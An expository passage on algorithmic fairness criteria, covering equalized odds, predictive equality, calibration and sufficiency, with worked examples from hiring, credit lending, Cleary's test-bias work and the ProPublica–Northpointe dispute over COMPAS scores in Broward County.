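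In hiring, applicants who are false negatives have the strongest complaint, and equal opportunity protects them. In detention, the strongest complaint comes from false positives, and predictive equality offers them the same protection. This reversal has even affected how researchers define equal opportunity. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues follow the original formula and define it as equal true positive rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), a later paper on the same kind of case, defines it as equal false positive rates. Both definitions make sense, because the second still protects people with the good outcome, which is labeled 0 in the later paper's data.

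A false positive can also do little harm. In diabetes screening, it means a healthy person gets a blood test.

### Which error rates two groups can share

Suppose an employer lowers its threshold from 1 to 0. At the start it selects nobody, so the true and false positive rates are both 0%, and at the end it selects everybody, so both are 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal) at every threshold. The top left corner represents perfect selection, so a more predictive score has a curve that bulges further towards it. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

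An employer can also reach points below the curve by randomizing. If it ignores the score and selects each applicant with probability p, both rates equal p, which puts it on the diagonal from corner to corner. By choosing at random between any two rules, it can reach every point on the straight line between them. It can therefore reach every point between the diagonal and the curve. Randomizing also replaces any inward dent in the curve with a straight line, and no rule that relies on the score can reach a point above the resulting curve.

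Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so they must share a point on the ROC plot. That point must lie on or below both groups' ROC curves. If one group's curve is lower everywhere, neither group can have a better combination of error rates than that curve allows.

The two groups may need different thresholds to reach the same point. Suppose the score ranks people equally well in both groups but runs 0.1 higher in group a. The two ROC curves then coincide, but a threshold of 0.5 in group b corresponds to 0.6 in group a, so a common threshold would put the groups at different points on the same curve. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this without randomizing decisions, and it also works wherever two different curves cross. At any other shared point, at least one group lies below its own curve, and the employer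 has to randomize its decisions for that group.

### Adjusting a finished system

Hardt and colleagues turned this geometry into a method that changes a system's decisions without retraining it. It uses only the score and the group, and works as follows:

1. Collect the scores, groups and outcomes of past cases, and draw each group's ROC curve.
2. Find the region that lies under all the curves and above the diagonal. Its upper edge follows whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate.
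3. Put a cost on each false positive and each false negative, and find the point on that edge with the lowest expected cost.
4. For a group whose curve passes through the point, use the one threshold that produces it.
5. For any other group, use two thresholds. Select everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and toss a weighted coin for the people in between.

Equal opportunity is simpler to satisfy than equalized odds because only the true positive rates have to match. Each group can stay on its own ROC curve, at the same true positive rate, so one threshold per group is enough when scores are continuous.

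The method also works on a system that outputs only decisions. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants in each group are qualified. The software selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in group a, but 70% and 40% in group b. Group b's rates are attainable in group a, so the employer leaves group b's decisions alone. In group a, it keeps a random 80% of the people the software selected and adds a random 30% of those it rejected. The new rates in group a are

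true positive rate: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70

false positive rate: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40

which match group b's. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this is the cheapest way to equalize the odds by adjusting these decisions. The employer now makes 350 mistakes about group a instead of 200, and still makes 350 about group b, whose members receive exactly the same decisions as before. Equal opportunity would cost less. The employer could keep a random seven eighths of its choices from group a, which lowers the true positive rate there to 70% and brings the total to about 588 mistakes, compared with 550 before any adjustment and 700 under equalized odds.

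The coin tosses raise another fairness problem, because a rejected applicant from group a has a 30% chance of having the decision reversed, while a rejected applicant from group b has none. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) makes the general objection that when the odds differ by group, members of one group cannot get the odds offered to the other. The method also openly uses group membership, which US law forbids for employment tests.

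If the original score is the best possible estimate of P(Y = 1 | X, A), the adjusted rule is the best of all rules that satisfy equalized odds, including any that a developer could build by retraining. If the score only approximates that estimate and losses lie between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest gap between the distributions of the score and the best estimate within any combination of group and outcome. The rule can still perform poorly, because it is guaranteed to be the best only among rules that satisfy equalized odds. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) builds on the same geometry with a method that works directly with each group's attainable rates instead of searching over thresholds.

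### Credit scores in four groups

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on credit scores that the US Federal Reserve had published in aggregate form. The sample has 301,536 scores from 2003. According to Barocas and colleagues, it contains both a score and an outcome for 174,047 people: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Here the positive decision is a loan and the positive outcome is no default, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

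They imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which is the rate at a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. For this lender, a false positive costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as a false negative. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five strategies.

| Strategy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's own most profitable threshold | 100% |
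| Race blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same share of non-defaulters get loans in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same share of non-defaulters, and same share of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same share of each group gets loans | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable strategies, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than other people who would have repaid. In a version of the analysis by Barocas and colleagues, where a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, the maximum-profit strategy has a true positive rate twice as high for Asian applicants as for Black applicants. Demographic parity reverses this disadvantage, but it also makes loans easier to get for Black people who would not have repaid. In the same version, the false positive rate under demographic parity is more than three times as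 high for Black applicants as for Asian applicants.

Equal opportunity gives non-defaulters in every group the same chance of getting a loan. Defaulters still have a better chance if they belong to a minority, because the scores predict default less accurately for minorities. Equalized odds removes this difference too, by classifying every group as inaccurately as the one that is hardest to predict. The lender therefore becomes more cautious, and non-defaulters in all groups find it slightly harder to borrow. This levelling down, which also occurs in the hiring example, explains why equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity.

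The profit figures may exaggerate the cost of the criteria. Only aggregate data were available, so nobody could retrain the score to meet a criterion, and Barocas and colleagues warn that results from adjusting thresholds alone may be too pessimistic. The ranking also reflects the choice of outcome. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it is more common and so shows the difference between the criteria more clearly. At the same cutoff, the chance of default on an individual new loan is only about 2%.

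### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

The main objection to requiring equal error rates is that applying the same cutoff to everyone usually violates the requirement, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose the base rates are those of the running example and the employer's score takes only two values, 0.8 and 0.05. In both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 are qualified, as are 5% of those who score 0.05. The employer selects everyone who scores above 0.5.

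| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, selected | 600 people, 480 qualified | 200 people, 160 qualified |
| Score 0.05, rejected | 400 people, 20 qualified | 800 people, 40 qualified |
| True positive rate | 480/500 = 96% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 120/500 = 24% | 40/800 = 5% |

The employer treats people alike if they have the same chance of being qualified, but it rejects 20% of the qualified people in group b and only 4% of those in group a, because more of group b's qualified people have low scores. To raise group b's true positive rate to 96%, it would have to select 640 of the 800 people with a score of 0.05, and 608 of them would be unqualified. Lowering group a's rate to 80% instead would mean rejecting 100 people who each have an 80% chance of being qualified.

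Whether an employer applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how many members of each group have high or low scores. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. If scores are calibrated, and half of group a scores 0.8 and half 0.2, while half of group b scores 0.6 and half 0.4, both base rates are 50%. A threshold of 0.5 gives true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in group a, and 60% and 40% in group b. The rates differ here because the employer knows less about group b. Someone who sees only the error rates cannot tell whether the gap comes from a difference between the groups or from a difference in the employer's information about them.

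The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) proves that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no decision rule that maximizes utility satisfies predictive equality. It illustrates the result with diabetes screening, using health survey data on about 15,000 US adults. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans, mainly because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11% compared with 9%). Closing the gap would mean testing white patients at lower risk while passing over Asian patients at higher risk. The case against doing so is strong because the patient bears both the burden of the test and the harm of a missed diagnosis, so nobody gains from the change. The case is harder to make for detention, because jailing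 one person is supposed to protect others.

### The public-safety cost in Broward County

A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. The study by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues had already estimated the possible downsides of such a rule. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, compiled by ProPublica for its analysis of COMPAS error rates. They kept 3,377 Black and white defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

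They first trained a model to predict violent reoffending from all the available features except race. Its AUC was 0.75, slightly better than the COMPAS score's 0.73. They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, first with no fairness criterion and then with each of three criteria in turn. They repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

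| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" means that the unconstrained rule would have released the person. Every rule detains the same number of people, so for each low-risk person detained, a higher-risk defendant is released, which leads to the extra crime.

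These are the smallest losses that the model allows, because Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues also proved which rules are best. Without a fairness criterion, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group. At a fixed false positive rate, a rule detains a fixed number of people in each group who would not have offended, so detaining more people means detaining more who would have. The rule can do this by replacing low-risk detainees with a larger number of higher-risk ones, until it detains everyone in the group above some threshold and no one below it.

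According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, if society's preferred threshold were a 25% risk of violent reoffending, equalizing false positive rates in Broward County would require a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Their text assigns the 17% to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since they go on to say that white defendants would face the overly strict standard. With the 17% threshold applied to white defendants, a white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go home.

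But in the same data, the single threshold detains 32% of the Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues present both sets of figures and say it is unclear which policy is best in a given situation, though they note that thresholds based on race would probably face the strictest form of constitutional review. The estimates come from one county and one detention rate, and they measure violent crime by arrests. The 7% is therefore evidence that the harm from equalizing error rates can be substantial, but it is a weaker guide to the size of that harm elsewhere.

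### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Defenders of the criterion reply that the objection takes the uncertainty for granted. A predictor makes mistakes because it lacks information, and those mistakes harm someone. Barocas and colleagues argue that separation directs attention to who is harmed, and that higher error rates often fall on groups that already suffer from past mistreatment. In the table of two-valued scores, the 40 qualified people in group b with a score of 0.05 have done nothing to deserve rejection. The employer cannot tell them apart from the other 760 people with that score, and under a single threshold they bear the whole burden of that uncertainty.

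Equalized odds shifts some of the burden of poor predictions to the decision-maker, which gives it a reason to collect better data. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to judge a small group, so it turns away that group's creditworthy members. Under equalized odds, the group with the lowest ROC curve limits the lender's profits from everyone, so better predictions for that group pay off even if it is small. Barocas and colleagues add that if nobody can improve the error rates of one group relative to others, it is doubtful whether machine learning should make the decision at all.

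This argument is most convincing when the gap comes from poor information, as in the example with equal base rates. The gap in Broward County mostly does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that predictions were about as good for Black defendants (an AUC of 0.76) as for white ones (0.75), although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Better data would still help in the long run, since a perfect predictor has no false positives in any group, but scores that become more accurate without becoming perfect may not bring the rates closer together.

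Worse data can bring the groups' false positive rates closer together. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave each merged group its average risk, which discards information. As the scores clustered around the average, fewer people exceeded the 25% threshold, and the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. An agency judged by false positive rates alone could therefore meet its target by using less information about Black defendants. Equalized odds is harder to game than predictive equality because it also compares true positive rates. That comparison should expose the tactic, since using a score that barely beats guessing means detaining dangerous and harmless people at similar rates.

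The false positive rate can also change when different people enter the system. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to charge large numbers of Black people with minor drug offences. Suppose a court detains 320 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, a rate of 32%. If the new policy brings in 1,300 more such people, all low-risk and released, the rate falls to 320 of 2,300, or 14%. The same 320 people are in jail, and 1,300 others now have a criminal case against them.

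Some remedies reduce the harm without separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, which reduces wrongful detentions in every group, or replacing jail with community supervision, which makes each mistake less harmful.

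## Scores that mean the same in every group

An employer reading a score does not yet know who is qualified. For that employer, the practical concern is whether a score of 0.8 means the same for an applicant from group a as for one from group b. The sufficiency criterion, Y ⊥ A | R, requires that it does. Among people with the same score, equal shares of each group must turn out to be qualified:

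P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r that occurs in both groups.

If a score violates sufficiency, its users have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this argument for sufficiency in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. COMPAS scores in Broward County are an example. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Some judges mentally discount women's scores for this reason, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

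### Calibration and its relatives

Sufficiency has three close relatives.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | P(Y = 1 \| R = r, A) is the same in every group |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 \| R = r) = r |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 \| R = r, A = a) = r, in every group a |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, A) is the same in every group |

Calibration lets people read the score as a probability. If 100 people score 0.6, about 60 should have a positive outcome, and calibration within groups requires this in each group separately. The score describes the rate among everyone who receives it, and Barocas and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability for any one person.

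Authors use different names for these criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "calibration" for sufficiency. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use "predictive parity" only if the groups match among people rejected as well as those selected.

Calibration within groups implies both calibration and sufficiency, because if the qualified share of people who score r is r in every group, it is the same in every group and equals r overall. Neither calibration nor sufficiency alone implies calibration within groups. COMPAS scores could satisfy sufficiency if a 7 meant the same for everyone, but they run from 1 to 10, so a 7 is not a probability. A score can also be calibrated overall because its errors in two groups cancel out. Suppose 100 people from each group score 0.6, and 70 of those in group a and 50 of those in group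 b are qualified. Overall, 120 of the 200 are qualified, which is 60%, but the score is too low for group a and too high for group b. A score that satisfies both sufficiency and calibration is calibrated within groups, because each group's share equals the overall share, which is r.

A decision is a score with only two values, so sufficiency for decisions means that groups have equal positive predictive values and equal negative predictive values. Predictive parity requires only that the positive predictive values be equal.

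### Turning a sufficient score into a calibrated one

Sufficiency is only slightly weaker than calibration within groups, because anyone who knows the outcomes can convert a sufficient score into a calibrated one by renaming its values. Barocas and colleagues prove this in three steps.

1. For each score r, let ℓ(r) be the share of people with that score who have a positive outcome. By sufficiency, this share is the same whichever group one looks at.
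2. Replace every score r with ℓ(r), for everybody.
3. Consider the people in one group whose new score is v. They may have had several different old scores, but at each of those old scores a share v of the group has a positive outcome. Pooling them leaves the share at v, so P(Y = 1 | ℓ(R) = v, A = a) = v in every group.

For example, if in each group 20% of the people who score 3 and 45% of those who score 7 are qualified, then 3 becomes 0.20 and 7 becomes 0.45. The same conversion table works for everybody, so the employer does not need to know anyone's group. The conversion may even reverse the ranking. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a score equal to 1 minus the true risk satisfies their version of the criterion.

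A score that violates sufficiency usually needs a different conversion for each group. Developers can use Platt scaling, a common method, by fitting a separate regression in each group that predicts the outcome from the score.

### Why a threshold can undo the equality

Employers usually apply a threshold to a score, and a score that is calibrated in both groups can then have different positive predictive values in each. Suppose the base rates are again 50% and 20%, and the score takes three values.

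| Score | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 people, 360 qualified | 50 people, 45 qualified |
| 0.6 | 160 people, 96 qualified | 120 people, 72 qualified |
| 0.1 | 440 people, 44 qualified | 830 people, 83 qualified |

With a threshold of 0.5, the employer selects 560 people from group a, of whom 456 are qualified, and 170 from group b, of whom 117 are qualified. The positive predictive values are 81% and 69%. For a score that is calibrated within groups, this value is simply the average score of the people selected:

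P(Y = 1 | R > t, A = a) = E[R | R > t, A = a].

Most of the people selected from group a score 0.9, and most of those selected from group b score 0.6, so the average scores of the people selected differ even though each score means the same in both groups. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the positive predictive value 90% in both groups, but then 23% of the people rejected from group a are qualified, compared with 16% in group b.

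Benger and Ligett note that if a score satisfies independence or separation, so does a decision made by applying a single threshold to it, but the same is generally not true of sufficiency. Sufficiency compares people with the same score, while a threshold groups people with different scores. Chouldechova mentions an exception for scores with only two values, where the threshold merges nothing and sufficiency carries over to the decision.

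An employer that insists on equal predictive values may have to treat people with equal scores differently. In the example, it could raise group b's predictive value to 81% by rejecting 100 of the 120 people in group b who score 0.6, while still hiring all 160 people in group a with the same score. Or it could lower group a's predictive value to 69% by hiring 120 more people from group a who score 0.1, of whom about 108 would be unqualified. Under the second option, 10% of the rejected people in each group are qualified, so the decisions fully satisfy sufficiency. But the employer would have to choose those 120 people at random from 440 with the same score.

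In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann (2022) shows that such drawbacks are typical. The best rule that satisfies sufficiency treats people unfairly within every group except one. If only the positive predictive values must match, the best rule sometimes selects the least promising members of a group. Benger and Ligett give a method for finding the best rule when scores have finitely many values. It finds the attainable pairs of predictive values for each group, then searches the pairs that are attainable for all groups.

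A sufficient score is attractive mainly because it allows people with equal scores to be treated equally. Predictive parity for decisions can require treating them differently, so this argument for sufficiency does not carry over to predictive parity. The distinction matters in practice because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, defended the score by showing that it satisfied predictive parity.

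### Cleary's test for biased tests

Sufficiency goes back to educational testing. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics asked whether admission and employment tests discriminated against Black candidates. In *Test Bias* (1966), T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, proposed counting a test as biased against or in favour of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for its members.

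The idea is to draw the straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores, and then see whether one group's grades fall consistently above or below it. An equivalent method adds group membership to the prediction:

predicted grade = α + β × score + γ × group.

If the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense, γ is zero and the slope β is the same in both groups, so knowing the group does not help predict grades once the score is known. This is sufficiency for average grades, with the added assumption that grades rise linearly with scores.

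Cleary applied the test to the SAT, the US college admission test, at three racially integrated colleges. Records of race were patchy and came from an admissions office, a list of Black students kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018). At two colleges in the east, Cleary found no significant difference between the lines for Black and white students. At the third, in the southwest, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so the test was slightly biased in their favour.

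Later, larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicts Black students' grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest another explanation, that the grades may be more biased than the test. Cleary's method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it treats the grades as correct.

In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's criterion and still lead to unfair selection. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. The calibrated score in the three-value example does not meet this standard at a threshold of 0.5, because the employer selects 560 people from group a, where 500 are qualified, but only 170 from group b, where 200 are qualified.

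Richard Darlington rewrote Cleary's criterion in terms of correlations. If the variables jointly follow a bell curve, the criterion requires

correlation of group and score = (correlation of group and performance) ÷ (correlation of score and performance).

Suppose group and performance have a correlation of 0.2. A good test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with performance, passes if its correlation with group is 0.25. A weak test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with performance, passes if its correlation with group is 0.5. A test can therefore predict performance less accurately, depend more on group membership and still count as unbiased.

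### Calibration as a by-product of training

Developers often get approximate calibration within groups without trying. Most training methods search for the score with the smallest average error on past cases, and miscalibration adds to that error. Suppose the system gives some people a score of r, but a share q of them has a positive outcome. Their average squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

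The first term does not depend on the score, and the second disappears when r = q. If people in group b with a score of 0.6 are qualified only half the time, lowering their score to 0.5 reduces their average squared error by 0.01. A training method will tend to make this correction if it has enough data and the features distinguish those people. A itself need not be among the features, because others can reveal the group.

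An ideal score equals P(Y = 1 | X), the true share of positive outcomes among people with the same features. Such a score is calibrated for every group that the features identify, because it is correct for every combination of features in the group.

Real scores only approach this ideal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compared a score with the best possible score based on both the features and the group. They proved that if the score's average squared error is higher by ε, the average gap between scores and actual rates is at most 4√ε overall, and at most 2√(ε/p) within a group that makes up a share p of the population. If ε is 0.0001, the limit is 4 percentage points overall but 20 points for a group that is 1% of the population, so a score can be very accurate overall and still badly wrong for a small minority.

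Barocas and colleagues demonstrate the effect on US census data. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict people's income class from American Community Survey answers in California, Texas and Florida. They did not try to calibrate the model. They then plotted the share of people with a positive outcome at each score, using people outside the training data. The curves for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women, all lay close to the diagonal, where the share equals the score.

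Liu and colleagues got similar results with a simpler model on an older census dataset of 48,842 people. When they removed gender or race from the features, calibration became only slightly worse. Adding training data improved calibration, which brought the score closer to sufficiency. It did not shrink the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, so the score came no closer to separation.

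Developers who aim only for accurate predictions already come close to sufficiency, so Barocas and colleagues conclude that requiring it "may not be much of an intervention". Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who expects ordinary machine learning to be fair once it has enough data.

### When training does not produce calibration

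Liu and colleagues list three conditions for this result: a sufficiently flexible model, enough training data, and features that approximately predict the group. If the third fails, more data does not help. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people in group a and 50 of 100 in group b were qualified. If all 200 had identical features, any fixed rule based on those features would give them all the same score. The most accurate choice would be 0.6, which is too low for group a and too high for group b.

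This can happen even with rich data. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform that keeps race and gender out of its model. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a similar model on the same features. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. The platform's returns suggest that it charged women too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men, and loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

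The platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses, which makes the size of the gaps less certain. Their direction is more certain, because the lender also lost a larger share of the money it lent to the groups that brought in less profit. Coots and colleagues show that adding race and gender to the model would correct the miscalibration, but they say doing so would violate US fair lending law. Requiring sufficiency would therefore have a large effect here, but the lender could not easily comply.

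Calibrating scores for many overlapping subgroups is even harder. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that minimizing error can be enough, but it often was not enough in the experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025).

### A calibrated lender who discriminates

The most serious objection to relying on calibration is that a calibrated score can still be used to deliberately harm people. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each neighbourhood, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live where defaults are more common. The bank scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both groups, and it can use them to justify refusing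 creditworthy Black applicants. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

For example, suppose Y = 1 means that the applicant repays, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is at least 0.7. Using income and credit history, the bank could sort applicants into strong ones, who repay 90% of the time, and weak ones, who repay 40% of the time, regardless of group. In the north of the city, 80% of applicants are strong, so the average repayment rate is 80%. In the south, 40% are strong, so the average is 60%.

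| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| North, score 0.8 | 800 applicants, 640 repay | 200 applicants, 160 repay |
| South, score 0.6 | 200 applicants, 120 repay | 800 applicants, 480 repay |
| Loans if the bank scores by neighbourhood | 800 | 200 |
| Loans if the bank scores by income and credit history | 720 | 480 |
| Strong applicants refused under neighbourhood scores | 80 | 320 |

The neighbourhood score and the score based on income and credit history are both perfectly calibrated within each group, so an auditor who checks only calibration cannot distinguish them. But a lender using the neighbourhood score rejects everyone in the south, including 320 of the 480 strong applicants in group b, and lends to 200 weak applicants in the north, 160 of whom belong to group a.

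The neighbourhood could be as large as the group itself. If the employer in the running example gives everyone in group a a score of 0.5 and everyone in group b a score of 0.2, the scores are calibrated within groups but contain no information except group membership. Liu and colleagues call such a score "pathological". *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that scores also stay calibrated if randomly chosen people are given their group's average score instead of their own.

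Averaging can also favour a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that if the average risk among white defendants is below the threshold for detention, a court could give all of them scores near that average and detain none. A designer who overlooks an important predictor produces the same kind of coarse score by accident.

A calibrated model can also treat otherwise identical people differently. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five language models that rated how urgently emergency patients needed care. With DeepSeek-V3.1, hospital admission rates for men and women with the same rating differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest gap. But the model also had the strongest directional bias of the five when only the patient's gender changed. Calibration compares outcomes for patients with the same rating, so it does not show whether changing a patient's gender would change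 the rating.

### Requiring accuracy as well

Defenders of calibration can reply that the bank is at fault for discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration is generally desirable but argue that a fair risk estimate must also consider all the available data. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) also discusses a lender with a cutoff of 0.7, and focuses on the information in the scores rather than parity between groups.

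An accuracy requirement reveals the bank's use of coarse scores in the example. When a score R is calibrated, its average squared error equals the average of R(1 − R), which is smaller when scores are closer to 0 or 1. Using neighbourhood scores instead of scores based on income and credit history raises this error from 0.132 to 0.176 in group a and from 0.168 to 0.224 in group b. If the bank earns 3 units on each repaid loan and loses 7 on each default, it breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment. The coarser scores then reduce its profit from 2,400 units to 1,000, which an unprejudiced bank would have no reason to accept.

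The auditor has to check accuracy separately for each group. A bank that discriminated more carefully could use income and credit history for group a and only the neighbourhood for group b. Its scores would still be calibrated within groups, and its overall error would be 0.178, lower than the 0.200 of a bank that used only neighbourhoods for everyone. But group b would gain nothing, and the same 320 strong applicants would be refused.

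Judging accuracy also requires a benchmark. To show that the bank ignored income, an auditor has to build a better score from the data the bank held, which requires access to those data. If the bank never asked about income, its neighbourhood score may be the most accurate one it can produce. A critic would then have to argue that the bank should have collected more information, and weigh the added expense and loss of privacy for the bank and its applicants against the loans that creditworthy people in the south would otherwise lose.

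## Why equal error rates conflict with equal predictive value

A court that uses a risk score has reason to want both equal error rates and equal predictive values. If false positive rates are equal, people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly labeled high risk, whatever their race. Equal predictive values let a judge infer the same chance of reoffending from a label for defendants of every race. In 2016 ProPublica showed that COMPAS had very unequal error rates for Black and white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that its predictive values were about equal, and both sides' main figures were correct. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported at the end of that year that four groups of researchers, working separately, had found the reason. If base rates differ between groups, a tool that makes mistakes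 cannot have both properties, except in a few special cases.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica published its investigation in May 2016 and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists obtained scores for people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They searched public records for new arrests within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

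Northpointe calls COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into one "higher risk" label because Northpointe's guide described both as of interest to supervision agencies. In the confusion matrix, Y = 1 is a new arrest and the positive decision is the higher-risk label, so a false positive is a person labeled higher risk whom the police did not arrest again. The counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

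| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |
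| Negative predictive value | 990/1,522 = 65.0% | 1,139/1,600 = 71.2% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

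Northpointe studied the same defendants but calculated how often the higher-risk label was wrong. Of those given the label, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the label was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. In a passage that ProPublica quotes in its response, the company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

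In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists who had no part in developing COMPAS, reached the same conclusion as Northpointe. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants using the standards of educational testing, which descend from Cleary's. The score ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Rearrest rates within each risk category were also similar for the two groups.

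| Risk category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Both sides also ran regressions, each of which tests one of the two criteria. ProPublica tested separation, with some extra factors held fixed, by predicting the score from race, the later outcome, age, sex and criminal history. It found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues tested sufficiency by predicting the outcome from race, the score, age and sex, and found that race added nothing significant once the score was in the model. They accused ProPublica of confusing its dependent and independent variables, since an arrest cannot affect a score given two years earlier. But testing whether people with the same outcome got the same scores requires holding the outcome fixed. The objection would be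 fair if ProPublica had been trying to explain how COMPAS works.

They also object that ProPublica forced COMPAS's three categories into two. They tried the other possible split, counting only scores of 8 and above as high risk. False positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. The ratio between the false positive rates grew from about two to almost three, though they present this as a somewhat different pattern. Chouldechova plotted the error rates at every cutoff and found them unbalanced across the range.

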